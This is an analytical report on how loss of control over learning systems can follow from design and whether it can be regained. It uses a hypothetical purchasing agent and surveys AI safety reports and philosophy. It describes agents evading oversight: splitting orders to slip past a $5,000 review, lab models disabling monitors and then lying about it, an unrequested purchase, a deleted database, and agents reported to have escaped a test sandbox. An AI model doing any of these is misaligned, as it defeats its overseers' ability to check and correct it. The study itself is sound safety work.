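# Can loss of control over learning systems follow from deliberate design, and can control be regained?

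## What it means to control a learning system, and to lose control of it

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes partly from data or experience, not only from rules its makers wrote. Examples include spam filters, recommendation engines, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. The worry that people might lose control of such machines is about as old as computing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The report lists loss of control under malfunctions.

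Deliberate choices may also lead people to lose control of a learning system. They may let a system keep changing after deployment, hand over decisions one at a time until they cannot take them back, or build a machine without an off switch because they want one that nobody can stop. Whether any of this amounts to losing control, and whether people can regain it, depends on what control is.

### Written rules and learned rules

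In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules. For example, a warehouse that sells spare parts for kitchen appliances might use a program that orders 100 more door seals when fewer than 40 remain. Anyone who can read the code knows what the program will do when 39 are left. If the result is bad, someone can find the line and change it.

Suppose the firm replaces this program with a purchasing agent, a program that picks suppliers, quantities and dates and sends the orders itself. Its makers write a learning procedure and a measure of success, rather than numbers such as "40" or "100". The measure might be sales served from stock minus the cost of buying and storing. They feed in five years of records, and the procedure adjusts many thousands of numerical weights until the agent's orders score well. The weights now contain some rule about door seals, but it isn't written in any single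 line, and the makers may be unable to state it.

Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours training will produce, and they describe an experiment that shows why. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The rules "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same score throughout training, so the score could not distinguish between them.

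If the makers stop training at this point and install the agent, it is a frozen system. It will order differently in January and July, because stock and prices differ, but the same situation will always meet with the same response (or the same odds, if chance plays a part). The agent that serves as the example from here on does not stop. Every night it takes in the results of its orders, including what sold, what ran out, what each supplier charged and how late the lorries came, and it adjusts its weights before morning. In symbols, with *x* for the situation on day *t*, θ for the weights, *q* for the orders and *r* for the results:

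*q*(*t*) = *f*(θ(*t*), *x*(*t*)) and θ(*t*+1) = *U*(θ(*t*), *r*(*t*))

For a frozen system, θ stays constant and the second equation drops out. When the system learns, an inspection on Monday covers only Monday's weights. The results also depend partly on the agent's own orders, which creates a feedback loop. If the agent orders too few door seals, the shelf runs empty and the day's sales are low. If the update treats low sales as low demand, the agent will then order even fewer. This can happen without a typing error in the code, and the people who wrote it may not have foreseen it.

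An agent can learn in use even if its weights are frozen. For example, it changes through experience when it keeps notes on its suppliers, or writes small tools for itself and uses them the next day.

### Four conditions for being in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom explain what control is. Their own definition starts with what people want, before considering the machine. Someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. The plausibility condition rules out travelling faster than light, and the reliability condition rules out winning a fair lottery. The condition about foregone conclusions rules out events that would happen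 anyway, such as the sunrise.

The definition separates the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach that goal. In the warehouse, the firm is the entity, and the agent is part of the system, along with the shelves, lorries and staff. Chin and colleagues chose this definition over a tidier one from engineering because they wanted it to also fit a schoolteacher or a governing party, who can be in control without physical levers.

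They write the idea as a yes-or-no function of a goal *g* and a system *s*. The answer is yes when *g* is plausible and *s* can reliably bring it about. An entity controls *g* if it has at least one such *s* available. An entity can therefore control one goal but not another, even when one is a subgoal of the other. The warehouse firm may control "keep the shelves full" but not "buy a third of our stock from local makers", if the agent gives it no way to ask for that.

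Control requires four conditions. The first is that people can set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Goals range from lasting ideals through strategic and tactical goals to operational ones. The firm wants to stay in business, so it aims to fill nearly all customers' orders from stock, and for that it needs 300 door seals by Thursday. The firm bought the agent to set operational goals like this last one, which it does by the thousand. Problems arise when the firm cannot change the higher-level goals. If rents rise, the manager may want to hold less stock, but she cannot change the agent's goal herself if its measure of success is in training code that only the vendor can edit. Goals can also shift gradually. Chin and colleagues describe a research community that moves from trying to publish good work to trying to publish a lot of it. A firm that checks the agent's dashboard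 every morning could similarly shift from serving customers to making the dashboard figures look good.

Next comes a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the warehouse, the agent runs one loop on stock and suppliers, and the staff have to run another on the agent. The staff's loop can fail at any step. Sensing suffers because monthly spending totals arrive late and hide the individual orders. Intervening may fall short because a stop button can hold back tomorrow's purchases without affecting the lorries already on the road. Deciding is probably the hardest step when a system learns in use. Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a good regulator needs a good model of whatever it regulates. The manager's model is her sense of what the agent tends to do, and every nightly update puts that sense a little further out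 of date.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures that act before or during use to prevent failures. It uses "oversight" for reviews after the fact and for work at the level of policy. A spending cap that software checks before each order is therefore control, while an auditor who reads last month's orders is doing oversight. The distinction matters especially for a learning agent, because the auditor's findings concern a version of the agent that has since changed. The paper also acknowledges that oversight can prevent failures only if some means of control supports it. This report uses "control" more broadly, to cover noticing, correcting and stopping together.

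The third condition is requisite variety, Ashby's term for enough capacity to meet disturbances from the surroundings. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety), and much human control is lost because people don't do all they could. The manager may have full authority to cancel any order, but it gives her little control if she has stopped cancelling them because each cancellation means a quarrel with the sales department. Volume and timing also limit control. A person who can check 100 orders a day can't keep up with an agent that places 4,000, and a firm that reviews the agent once a quarter lets about ninety updates pass between reviews. The agent needs variety too, and five years of records without a port strike leave it poorly equipped for one.

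Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if it puts the other at risk. An agent scored on purchase prices but not storage costs will fill the aisles with cheap bulk lots. People do the same. A driver who earns a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address can scan the parcel there and keep it. Parts can also conflict even when each does its own job. Two booksellers on Amazon used repricing programs that reacted to each other, which drove the price of one book above $23 million.

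Variety and alignment often conflict. A hard cap of $5,000 per order keeps the agent close to the finance director's wishes, but it also prevents the agent from stocking up before a strike. Chin and colleagues connect this conflict with what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which people at the top of an institution have to give up some control lower down to reach their larger aims.

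### Whose control, and at what level

None of the four conditions ever holds completely. A goal may fail despite good planning, every loop has faults, no system is ready for every disturbance, and any system that contains other agents leaves them some power. Control therefore comes in degrees, and a claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies who has control and at what level. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had opened four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost those compartments but kept the ship. It opened five, and the ship sank.

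Suppose the agent in the warehouse buys far too many door seals for a week. The stock clerk has lost control of door seals, but the firm can afford them and has a yard to store them in, so it has lost nothing it much cares about. Or suppose the vendor can halt and retrain the agent from its own offices, but the warehouse staff cannot. The vendor then has control that the manager lacks, and whether "humans" control the agent depends on which humans are meant. A supplier who has worked out how the agent reacts to discounts may steer it better than its owner does.

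On this account, losing control is an ordinary event. Disruption is enough, so the machine need not be anything like superintelligent or gain any control itself. The loss is often brief, as when a lorry skids on a wet road but the driver recovers and arrives safely. The drawback of such a broad account is that a broken thermostat also counts as a loss of control, which makes the term less alarming.

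There is also an objection from the opposite side. Watson and Brezovec, building on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's systems theory, hold that nobody controls complex social systems and that outsiders can only perturb them. Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec still allow people to observe such a system and shape its conditions, and that doing this well enough to get reliable results is control, though imperfect. The reply seems right, at least for the warehouse, because without it we couldn't describe the difference between a week when the manager can correct the agent's behavior and a week when she can't.

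### Definitions of loss of control

Official definitions are narrower and cover AI systems that escape the control of the people responsible for them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described general-purpose AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026, the second report replaced that clause with the condition that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) kept the first report's clause in July.

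The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the risk of loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not depend on whether humans can regain that ability. The Code lists self-improvement as a possible source of the risk, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal.

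Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these texts and found that their definitions of loss of control conflict. They found no settled definition in older industries either. In car safety, the term can mean a turning motion that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path, and in aviation, a departure from the intended flight path. Drivers and pilots can recover from both kinds of loss of control.

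So they built a scale of their own. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that at least one of four official definitions could cover, of which 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. They placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is a matter of how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm. Three degrees came out of this:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure that Stix and colleagues took from a 2011 United States threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation.
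- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Eight of the scenarios fell into the middle degree, four into the last and none into the first. Stix and colleagues conclude that Deviation should not count as loss of control, and they warn against false alarms. One of their examples of Deviation is a coding agent that wiped a production database after being told to change nothing. In another, which resembles the warehouse case, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without asking, although the user had told it only to find the cheapest option.

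The scale is sensible for a government deciding what to prepare for, but less useful for asking about recovery. Risk scenarios are usually about disasters, so the absence of low-damage ones may reflect what writers find worth describing more than what the term means. The two axes are also one axis in practice, because Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence and used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, which leaves out losses of control that do little economic damage but can't be reversed, as well as expensive ones that staff end within the hour. The threshold also doesn't account for who bears the loss, so an agent that permanently ruins the warehouse firm, at a cost of $20 million, stays far below it.

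### Active and passive loss

Definitions also differ on how control is lost. The loss is active when the system works against oversight, and passive when people stop exercising oversight, or can no longer do so effectively, without the system resisting. The second safety report concentrates on the active form in its chapter on loss of control and discusses over-reliance on AI mostly in another. The Singapore Consensus includes both forms.

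The active form does not require conscious malice. The second safety report defines the relevant capabilities, including deception, only by a system's outputs and their effects. Suppose the manager reviews every order above $5,000. Blocked orders lead to empty shelves and poor scores, so the nightly updates favour orders that get through, and after some weeks the agent splits large orders into pieces of $4,900. The review no longer works, although nobody taught the agent to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues report starker laboratory cases, in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. A person could also design or instruct a system to undermine control, which would count as deliberate loss.

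In passive loss of control, the agent does nothing unusual. It performs well for a year, and the manager approves its orders without reading them. The two buyers who knew the suppliers by name retire, and the firm does not replace them. Chin and colleagues describe the pattern more generally, with people losing skills after long reliance on AI and organisations cutting staff because they believe AI has replaced them. The Singapore Consensus adds the largest-scale case, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

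The two forms mix easily. Order-splitting succeeds for longer when nobody is reading the orders.

### What the choice of definition settles

Take two cases. In the first, the agent overruns its budget for three weeks despite repeated instructions, and then the staff switch it off in an afternoon. In the second, the agent behaves normally, but the buyers have gone, every supplier contract runs through the agent's account, and the firm would need two ruinous years to rebuild a purchasing department. Official definitions have far larger and more general systems in mind. With scale set aside, they sort the cases like this:

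| Definition | Three-week overrun | Dependence on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Loss, for the manager, while it lasted | Loss, once the firm wants to change course and cannot |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss: the staff could not reliably direct the agent | Loss, if the staff cannot in practice shut it down |
| "No clear path" (2025 report, Singapore Consensus) | No loss | Doubtful: the path is long but visible |
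| "Extremely costly or impossible" (2026 report) | No loss | Loss, if two ruinous years are cost enough |

The bottom rows show how much the answer depends on the wording. If loss of control means that regaining it is impossible, then people cannot regain lost control, by definition. "Extremely costly" means that recovery is possible, but only with enormous sacrifice. "No clear path" describes what people know at the time, so a path may exist that no one has found yet.

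All three wordings have the awkward consequence that a quick and easy recovery means control was never lost. Easy recovery from a loss of control is therefore impossible by definition, and people in the middle of an incident cannot be sure whether the term applies. Stix and colleagues raise a related difficulty, calling loss of control a creeping problem in which the moment of loss may be hard to pinpoint.

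There are still good reasons for a narrow definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the one from the second safety report because it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a different urgency. It then builds its response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Emergency planners need such a limit, but studying whether control can be regained requires a definition that leaves the answer open.

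From here on, "loss of control" has the wider sense of a state in which the people concerned can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, for however long that lasts. Whether they can regain control is an open question, and the answer may depend on the system, the people and what they are willing to give up. Regaining control also does not undo the harm already done, so the manager who gets her agent back under control still has a yard full of door seals. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not stand the fallen ones up again.

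## What makes a loss of control deliberate

People can tell that they have lost control of a system by looking at what they can still do with it. To tell whether the loss was deliberate, they have to look at what the system's designers knew and wanted when they made their choices, because the outcome can look the same either way.

### Four ways to lose the purchasing agent

A loss of control is most plainly deliberate when it is the goal. The founder of the warehouse firm, who is about to retire, has promised three local workshops that the firm will keep buying from them. He doesn't trust his successors to honor the promise, so he pays the vendor to build a purchasing agent that nobody at the firm can redirect or switch off. The founder's plan fails if the next manager finds a way to stop the agent.

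The loss can also be a foreseen side effect, which a designer expects and accepts but does not aim at. The manager approves every order above $5,000 herself, which takes a day, and her competitors ship sooner. She removes the approval step, knowing that the lorries will now leave before anyone at the firm sees a bad order. She would gladly keep some way of catching mistakes if it added no delay, but she can't find one.

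Sometimes nobody foresees the loss although somebody should have. The vendor switches on nightly learning and leaves the $5,000 review in place, but its engineers never ask how the agent might learn to get round the review. Within weeks the agent is splitting orders, as described earlier. The engineers could have foreseen this, because Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their feedback rewards by mistake. Designers can foresee more when other people have already studied the problem, so a design may be negligent in 2026 even if its failure would have been bad luck in 1965.

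Finally, there are malfunctions that no reasonable designer would expect. For example, a faulty batch of memory chips that passed every usual test could corrupt both the agent's weights and the routine that carries out the stop command.

### Intending a loss and foreseeing it

Moral philosophers have long distinguished between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and the founder and the manager fall on opposite sides of that distinction. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees pain but doesn't intend it. The usual test is to imagine that the result doesn't occur. If the patient felt no pain, the dentist would be pleased, but a torturer using the same drill would have failed. People intend the means they choose as well as their ends, so the dentist does intend to make a hole in the tooth.

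By this test, the founder intends the loss of control, because it is his means of keeping the promise. The manager doesn't, since she would be relieved if someone caught the bad orders anyway. Her case is less clear than the dentist's, because she does intend to remove the approval step, and a critic could object that removing it and giving up control over large orders are one act under two descriptions. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A man who blows up an occupied car, for example, can hardly claim that he intended only the explosion. The manager has a better answer than the bomber, because she could have removed the step and kept control if her bank had offered to hold suspicious payments without slowing her orders down. Such an offer wouldn't have helped the founder, who wanted nobody to have control.

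Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters to blame, but it matters less here because both people know what they are causing. In the rest of this report, a loss of control is deliberate when someone knowingly causes it, either as an aim or as a side effect they accept. If the vendor's engineers deliberately switch on learning without thinking about the review, the resulting loss of control is not deliberate.

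Knowledge comes in degrees, which complicates this. Suppose the vendor leaves out a remote stop command and puts the chance that a given customer will lose control of its agent within a year at 2%. With one customer, the vendor has accepted a small risk, and a loss would be a surprise. With 1,000 customers, it should expect about 20 losses a year. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about two in a billion. The vendor therefore knows that some customers will lose control, though it can't say which, and a loss would surprise any one of them.

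### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that people can lose control through design, with nothing broken, has four premises:

1. People control a learning system only while somebody can notice what it does, decide whether to correct it, and intervene in time.
2. A designer knowingly removes one of these abilities, or builds the system without it.
3. No other device or procedure supplies it.
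4. Nobody else holds it.

If all four are true, then nobody is in control of the system, and the designer's choice is the reason.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse AI coding agents used inside the companies that develop them. They define loss of control there as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. They worry that monitoring with a 30-minute lag may be too slow for agents that act so quickly. A designer can thus take away people's ability to intervene by making the system act faster than they can respond, even if the stop button is left unchanged.

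The second premise requires that the designer removed a check that worked. If the manager had spent the past year clicking "approve" without reading, deleting the step would change very little, because she would already have lost control passively.

In practice the argument will most often fail at the third or fourth premise. After the manager removes the approval step, her bank may still refuse payments above some limit, a supplier may call to confirm an order for 90,000 door seals, or the vendor may be able to halt the agent from its own office. Any of these would restore some of the control she removed. Outsiders often can't tell whether such backstops exist. Carlucci and colleagues used leading AI companies' published safety frameworks, system documents and enacted regulation to reconstruct how a generic company governs its internal agents. They found a named controller with the authority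 to expand an agent's deployment before an audit, but none with the authority to reduce it. They also found no one named who could pause, restrict or reroute the agents. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may well have such people and not mention them. If so, a company could easily refute the fourth premise by naming one.

This argument does not show that the *loss* is deliberate. Suppose the manager removes the approval step because she believes, wrongly, that the bank will stop any large payment. All four premises hold, and her deliberate choice has led to a loss of control, but she did not give up control knowingly. For the loss itself to be deliberate, she must also have known that nothing and nobody else would replace the check she removed. This fifth premise is about a state of mind, and it is the hardest of the five to prove about a company.

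### Can people lose what they give away?

Someone who deliberately hands a task to a machine has not obviously lost control of it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci has made this case in several works. *The Control Paradox* (2020) observes that people often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that it will take control away from them. *Are drones out of control?* (2016), a post on military drones, argues that the view that delegating critical tasks to a machine must reduce overall control comes from a flawed idea of control. *Who’s Afraid of Robots?* (2014) argues that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and that the hard part is finding the limits of sustainable delegation.

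Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, gives the example of a passenger who indirectly controls where a car goes by giving instructions that the chauffeur follows, without touching the wheel. Chin and colleagues likewise hold that people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling an AI system. A manager whose AI agent keeps the shelves fuller than her buyers did may have gained control over what she wanted in the first place, which was full shelves.

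However, the passenger's control lasts only while the chauffeur obeys. Nyholm also discusses a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 even though a safety driver was inside, and remarks that in such cases people lose control "by giving it away". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that fully delegating decisions to AI systems *is* losing control, because the systems would no longer follow human commands or intentions.

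Part of this disagreement is about the word "lose". Loss of control here means a state, whether or not people entered it willingly. For example, a man who willingly gives his house to his nephew can no longer sleep there unless the nephew agrees. Di Nucci's point holds for delegation proper, in which the person can still take the decision back, but not for gifts that nobody can revoke.

Even if people can't lose control that they give away themselves, they can lose control that a designer gives away for them. The founder gives away his successors' control along with his own, without their agreement. Or suppose a vendor drops the stop button from its cheapest edition to save on support calls. The vendor can still halt its own copy, but its customers can't halt theirs. Nyholm lists several dimensions of control that may lie with different people: whether a thing follows one's wishes, how well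 one understands it, and whether one can monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. A designer can settle most of these for people who had no part in the decision.

### Did anybody have control to begin with?

The computer scientist Edward A. Lee answers the title question of *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) by saying that "we never had control", so we cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues cite this position as a challenge to the whole notion of loss of control. Lee rejects what he calls digital creationism, the idea that technology results from top-down intelligent design. After 40 years of writing software, he came to see engineers as agents of mutation in an evolutionary process. Their tools, libraries and programming languages shape the product more than their deliberate decisions do, and the surrounding culture determines whether it survives. He cites the French philosopher Alain,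 who wrote that the sea in effect designs the fishing boats of Brittany, because they all copy earlier boats and badly made ones sink before anyone can copy them.

Lee's argument is persuasive about the direction of technology as a whole. Lee asks who "we" are, and calls it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. But a person can still control a particular system until somebody takes that ability away. A fisherman who has no say in how boats evolve can turn the tiller, and the manager who can't influence the future of purchasing software can cancel Thursday's order. Lee also allows that people can nudge the process, as gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker. Reliable nudges are control too, as in the earlier reply to Watson and Brezovec, and people can lose the ability to give them.

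Lee's account casts more doubt on the word "deliberate". The vendor's agent might have no stop command because an engineer started from a free template that lacked one, and the template's author had copied an older template. In that case, nobody decided that customers should be unable to stop the agent. If most software is made this way, fewer losses of control are deliberate than a list of design features would suggest, and more resemble the case of the negligent vendor.

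### Would anyone choose it?

Bengio and colleagues list motives that some people might have for designing a system to escape control: malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems, which may lead some users to want to remove restrictions for ethical reasons. The first *International AI Safety Report* also mentions a wish to protect a system from outside interference, and quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who holds that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

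Nyholm offers a milder ethical reason for doubts about full control. He argues that it is wrong to want to control another person completely, and that the more a robot resembles a human, the more problematic it becomes, at least symbolically, to want complete control over it. Nyholm doesn't conclude that people should build robots they can't stop, and he thinks control over AI is good where it amounts to a form of self-control. Still, this argument could lead a thoughtful person with no wish to harm anyone to think that less control is better.

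Both safety reports acknowledge that no one knows how many people hold such views strongly enough to act on them. The first report also notes that one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a loss of control if safeguards are poor, and that researchers had done little work on safeguards against intentional loss.

These motives matter only when losing control is the aim. A competitor who ships a day sooner is reason enough for the manager to delete her approval step, even if she has no unusual philosophy. In the first report, competitive pressure is a reason for companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would, and Bengio and colleagues describe similar pressure to cut back safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. It is therefore fair to doubt that anyone would act like the founder, but that doubt doesn't extend to the manager,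 who chose to give up control without wanting to lose it.

### Where official texts put a deliberate loss

A diagram in the first safety report sorts scenarios by whether the AI system actively undermines human control and, if so, whether someone designed or instructed it to. According to the caption, researchers had paid most attention to scenarios in which the system actively undermines control although nobody designed or instructed it to.

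The diagram thus separates intended from unintended losses only when they are active. The manager's loss is passive because her agent never resists anyone, yet she chose it knowingly, and the diagram has no separate category for that. The founder's agent is also hard to classify. If it fights attempts to shut it down, the loss is active and intended. If he had it built without an off switch, it resists nobody, so the diagram counts the most deliberate loss as passive.

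In the second report, Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine control, but they still place their chapter on loss of control under malfunctions. An agent that resists shutdown because its owner told it to has not malfunctioned. Human choices play a larger part in their discussion of the deployment environment, one of three factors that they think a loss of control would require. It covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is allowed to do. Someone decided each of these for the purchasing agent, including whether it may pay suppliers without asking.

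The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes choices that companies are making now (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Companies deployed many more AI agents in 2025 and gave them greater autonomy, and the trend continued into 2026. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI internally, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Some developers also publish their models' weights, which spreads the risks across borders irreversibly and lets other people remove the safeguards fairly easily. A developer that knows this and publishes anyway accepts that it can never recall the model, so the loss of control is a foreseen side effect. The consensus also reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so at least some were foreseeable.

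Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides losses of control that people could still reverse, at extreme cost, into two classes. In adversarial loss, an advanced AI system intentionally tries to undermine human control. Accidental loss has systemic causes, such as overdependence on AI or groups of agents that interact too fast for humans to oversee. Neither class is defined by what a human chose. A system that resists control because its owner told it to would presumably count as adversarial, and a society that knowingly dismantled its own oversight would count as accidental.

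Gruetzemacher's division suits his purpose, which is to plan a response. An adversary adapts to countermeasures, while a systemic process ends once someone breaks the connections that drive it. Who wanted the loss of control may not matter during the emergency, but it matters soon afterwards, because that person may restart the system. Neither class provides for a human opponent.

Uuk and colleagues name deliberate design as one source of active loss, but study only the unintentional kind. They rated 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and found loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence from models available up to mid-2025. Their rating doesn't apply to the founder's scheme, which requires none of these properties; an agent without an off switch, for example, can keep running without deceiving anyone.

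### Accidents as products of design

One school of safety engineering treats nearly every accident, even an apparent malfunction, as a failure of design. Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods, including fault tree analysis, but set them aside because they trace a harm to failures of individual parts and often assume a clear triggering event. A gradual loss of control may involve neither a failed part nor a clear trigger.

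The alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers who use it begin with safety constraints, the limits a system must stay within to be safe, and model the people and machines responsible for keeping it there. An accident means the system left those limits, so control was inadequate somewhere, and the engineers look for where the arrangement of people and machines allowed this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this approach to AI. One of its central observations is that a system can become dangerous even when each AI component operates exactly as its makers trained it to.

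STPA, the method of analysis that goes with STAMP, has four steps. For the warehouse they might run as follows:

- *Losses and hazards.* The loss to prevent is bankruptcy. The hazard is that the agent commits more money than the firm has.
- *Control structure.* The manager sets a monthly spending cap, the agent orders within it, and the accounts department sends her the total four weeks later.
- *Unsafe control actions.* The manager raises the cap for December while the latest total she has seen is October's.
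- *Scenarios.* Since October the agent has learned that suppliers give discounts on bulk orders, so it spends whatever the cap allows.

The fault in this story is that someone gave the manager monthly figures for a system that changes nightly. The agent found good prices, the accounts department kept to its schedule, and the manager acted sensibly on the figures she had.

STAMP also makes it harder to say which losses belong to the fourth kind, the unexpected malfunction. In the case of the faulty memory chips, which looked like pure bad luck, an engineer trained in STAMP would ask why a single fault could disable both the agent and its stop command. The engineer would probably conclude that the vendor should never have run the two on the same machine. This reasoning risks hindsight bias, because almost any accident looks avoidable to people who know how it happened.

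An accident can result from a system's design without being deliberate. The analysis identifies where control was inadequate, but not what the designer knew. If the vendor reads the four steps above and changes nothing, however, it has foreseen a loss that before then it only should have foreseen. Regulators therefore have good reason to require hazard analysis, since a careless company might otherwise avoid it to remain ignorant of the risks.

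The STAMP paper covers a simple type of control system and leaves systems that modify their own training process or architecture for later work. This limit matters for learning systems because a diagram of who controls what can go out of date with the next nightly update, just as an inspection can.

### A legal test of "foreseen"

The difference between a foreseen loss and a foreseeable one came before the courts in November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI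 over hacking risks*, also reports that Bonta blames the company's poor security practices.

The state's allegations closely match the premises of the argument. The state alleges that during experiments and training OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections that it builds into its public models, which fits the premise of knowing removal. It describes the test environment as exploitable, so nothing else made up for the missing protections. It also alleges that monitoring was inadequate, since OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

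OpenAI's best defence probably lies in the third premise. A laboratory has an ordinary reason to remove safeguards during a test, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The isolated environment is meant to prevent harm in the safeguards' place. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed controls designed to isolate them from the internet, and said it was building more isolated environments and adding monitoring. If the company reasonably believed in July that the isolation would hold, it removed the safeguards deliberately but did not foresee the loss of control. If it knew that the isolation was weak, the loss begins to look like a risk it accepted.

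The state's complaint leaves both possibilities open, alleging that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it had seen them and foresaw the danger from then on, whereas missing them would be negligence at most. The court may not have to decide which happened, because the state does not accuse OpenAI of wanting the attack in either of its legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is asking for court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

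The state must still prove its allegations. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, and it had made only 27 of these incidents public. This may be the most telling allegation on the question of foresight, but how much it proves depends on how many of the escapes came before July and how closely they resembled what happened then.

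## Wiener and Samuel on machines that outplay their programmers

In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed about how much the maker of a learning machine can foresee. Wiener, the mathematician behind cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people could lose control of machines that learned to outdo them. His main example was a checkers (draughts) program written by Samuel, who worked at IBM. Samuel replied in *Science* four months later with "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation: A Refutation".

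### How the checkers program learned

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. He chose checkers because the rules are simple but nobody could work the game out to the end, which would have required checking about 10^40 choices of move. The program therefore looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and estimated how good the resulting positions were. It then worked backwards, assuming its opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program, and made the move that came out best.

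The estimate was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* measures the program's lead over its opponent in some respect, such as mobility (freedom to move), and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Samuel fixed the term for piece advantage himself. He also supplied a list of 38 other features, and the program chose 16 of them and set their weights.

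To adjust the weights, the program needed a way to detect wrong scores. Samuel relied on even a rough scoring rule giving a better estimate when the program applies it several moves ahead. At each turn, the program compared the score it had saved from its previous turn with a new one based on looking ahead. Samuel called the new score minus the saved one delta. If delta was negative, the earlier score had been too high, and the features that had raised it should have had less weight.

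The program didn't change the weights directly. For each feature it kept a number *C*, between −1 and 1, which recorded how consistently the feature's contribution had had the same sign as delta. After each turn it updated this number:

*C*(new) = *C*(old) + (*s* − *C*(old)) / *N*

Here *s* is 1 if the two signs agree and −1 if they differ. *N* rises from 16 to 256 as the feature gets more use, so *C* changes more slowly later. The feature with the highest *C* got the largest weight. Another feature got half that weight if the highest *C* was between one and two times its own *C*, and a quarter if it was between two and three times its own.

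This example of one update uses invented numbers and only two adjustable features. The sides are equal in pieces, so piece advantage adds nothing to the score. The program has much more mobility than its opponent but slightly less control of the centre, and it scores the position at 32 − 4 = 28. A turn later, looking ahead gives a score of only 10, so delta is −18.

| | Mobility | Centre control |
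|---|---|---|
| Lead over the opponent | +4 | −1 |
| Weight before | 8 | 4 |
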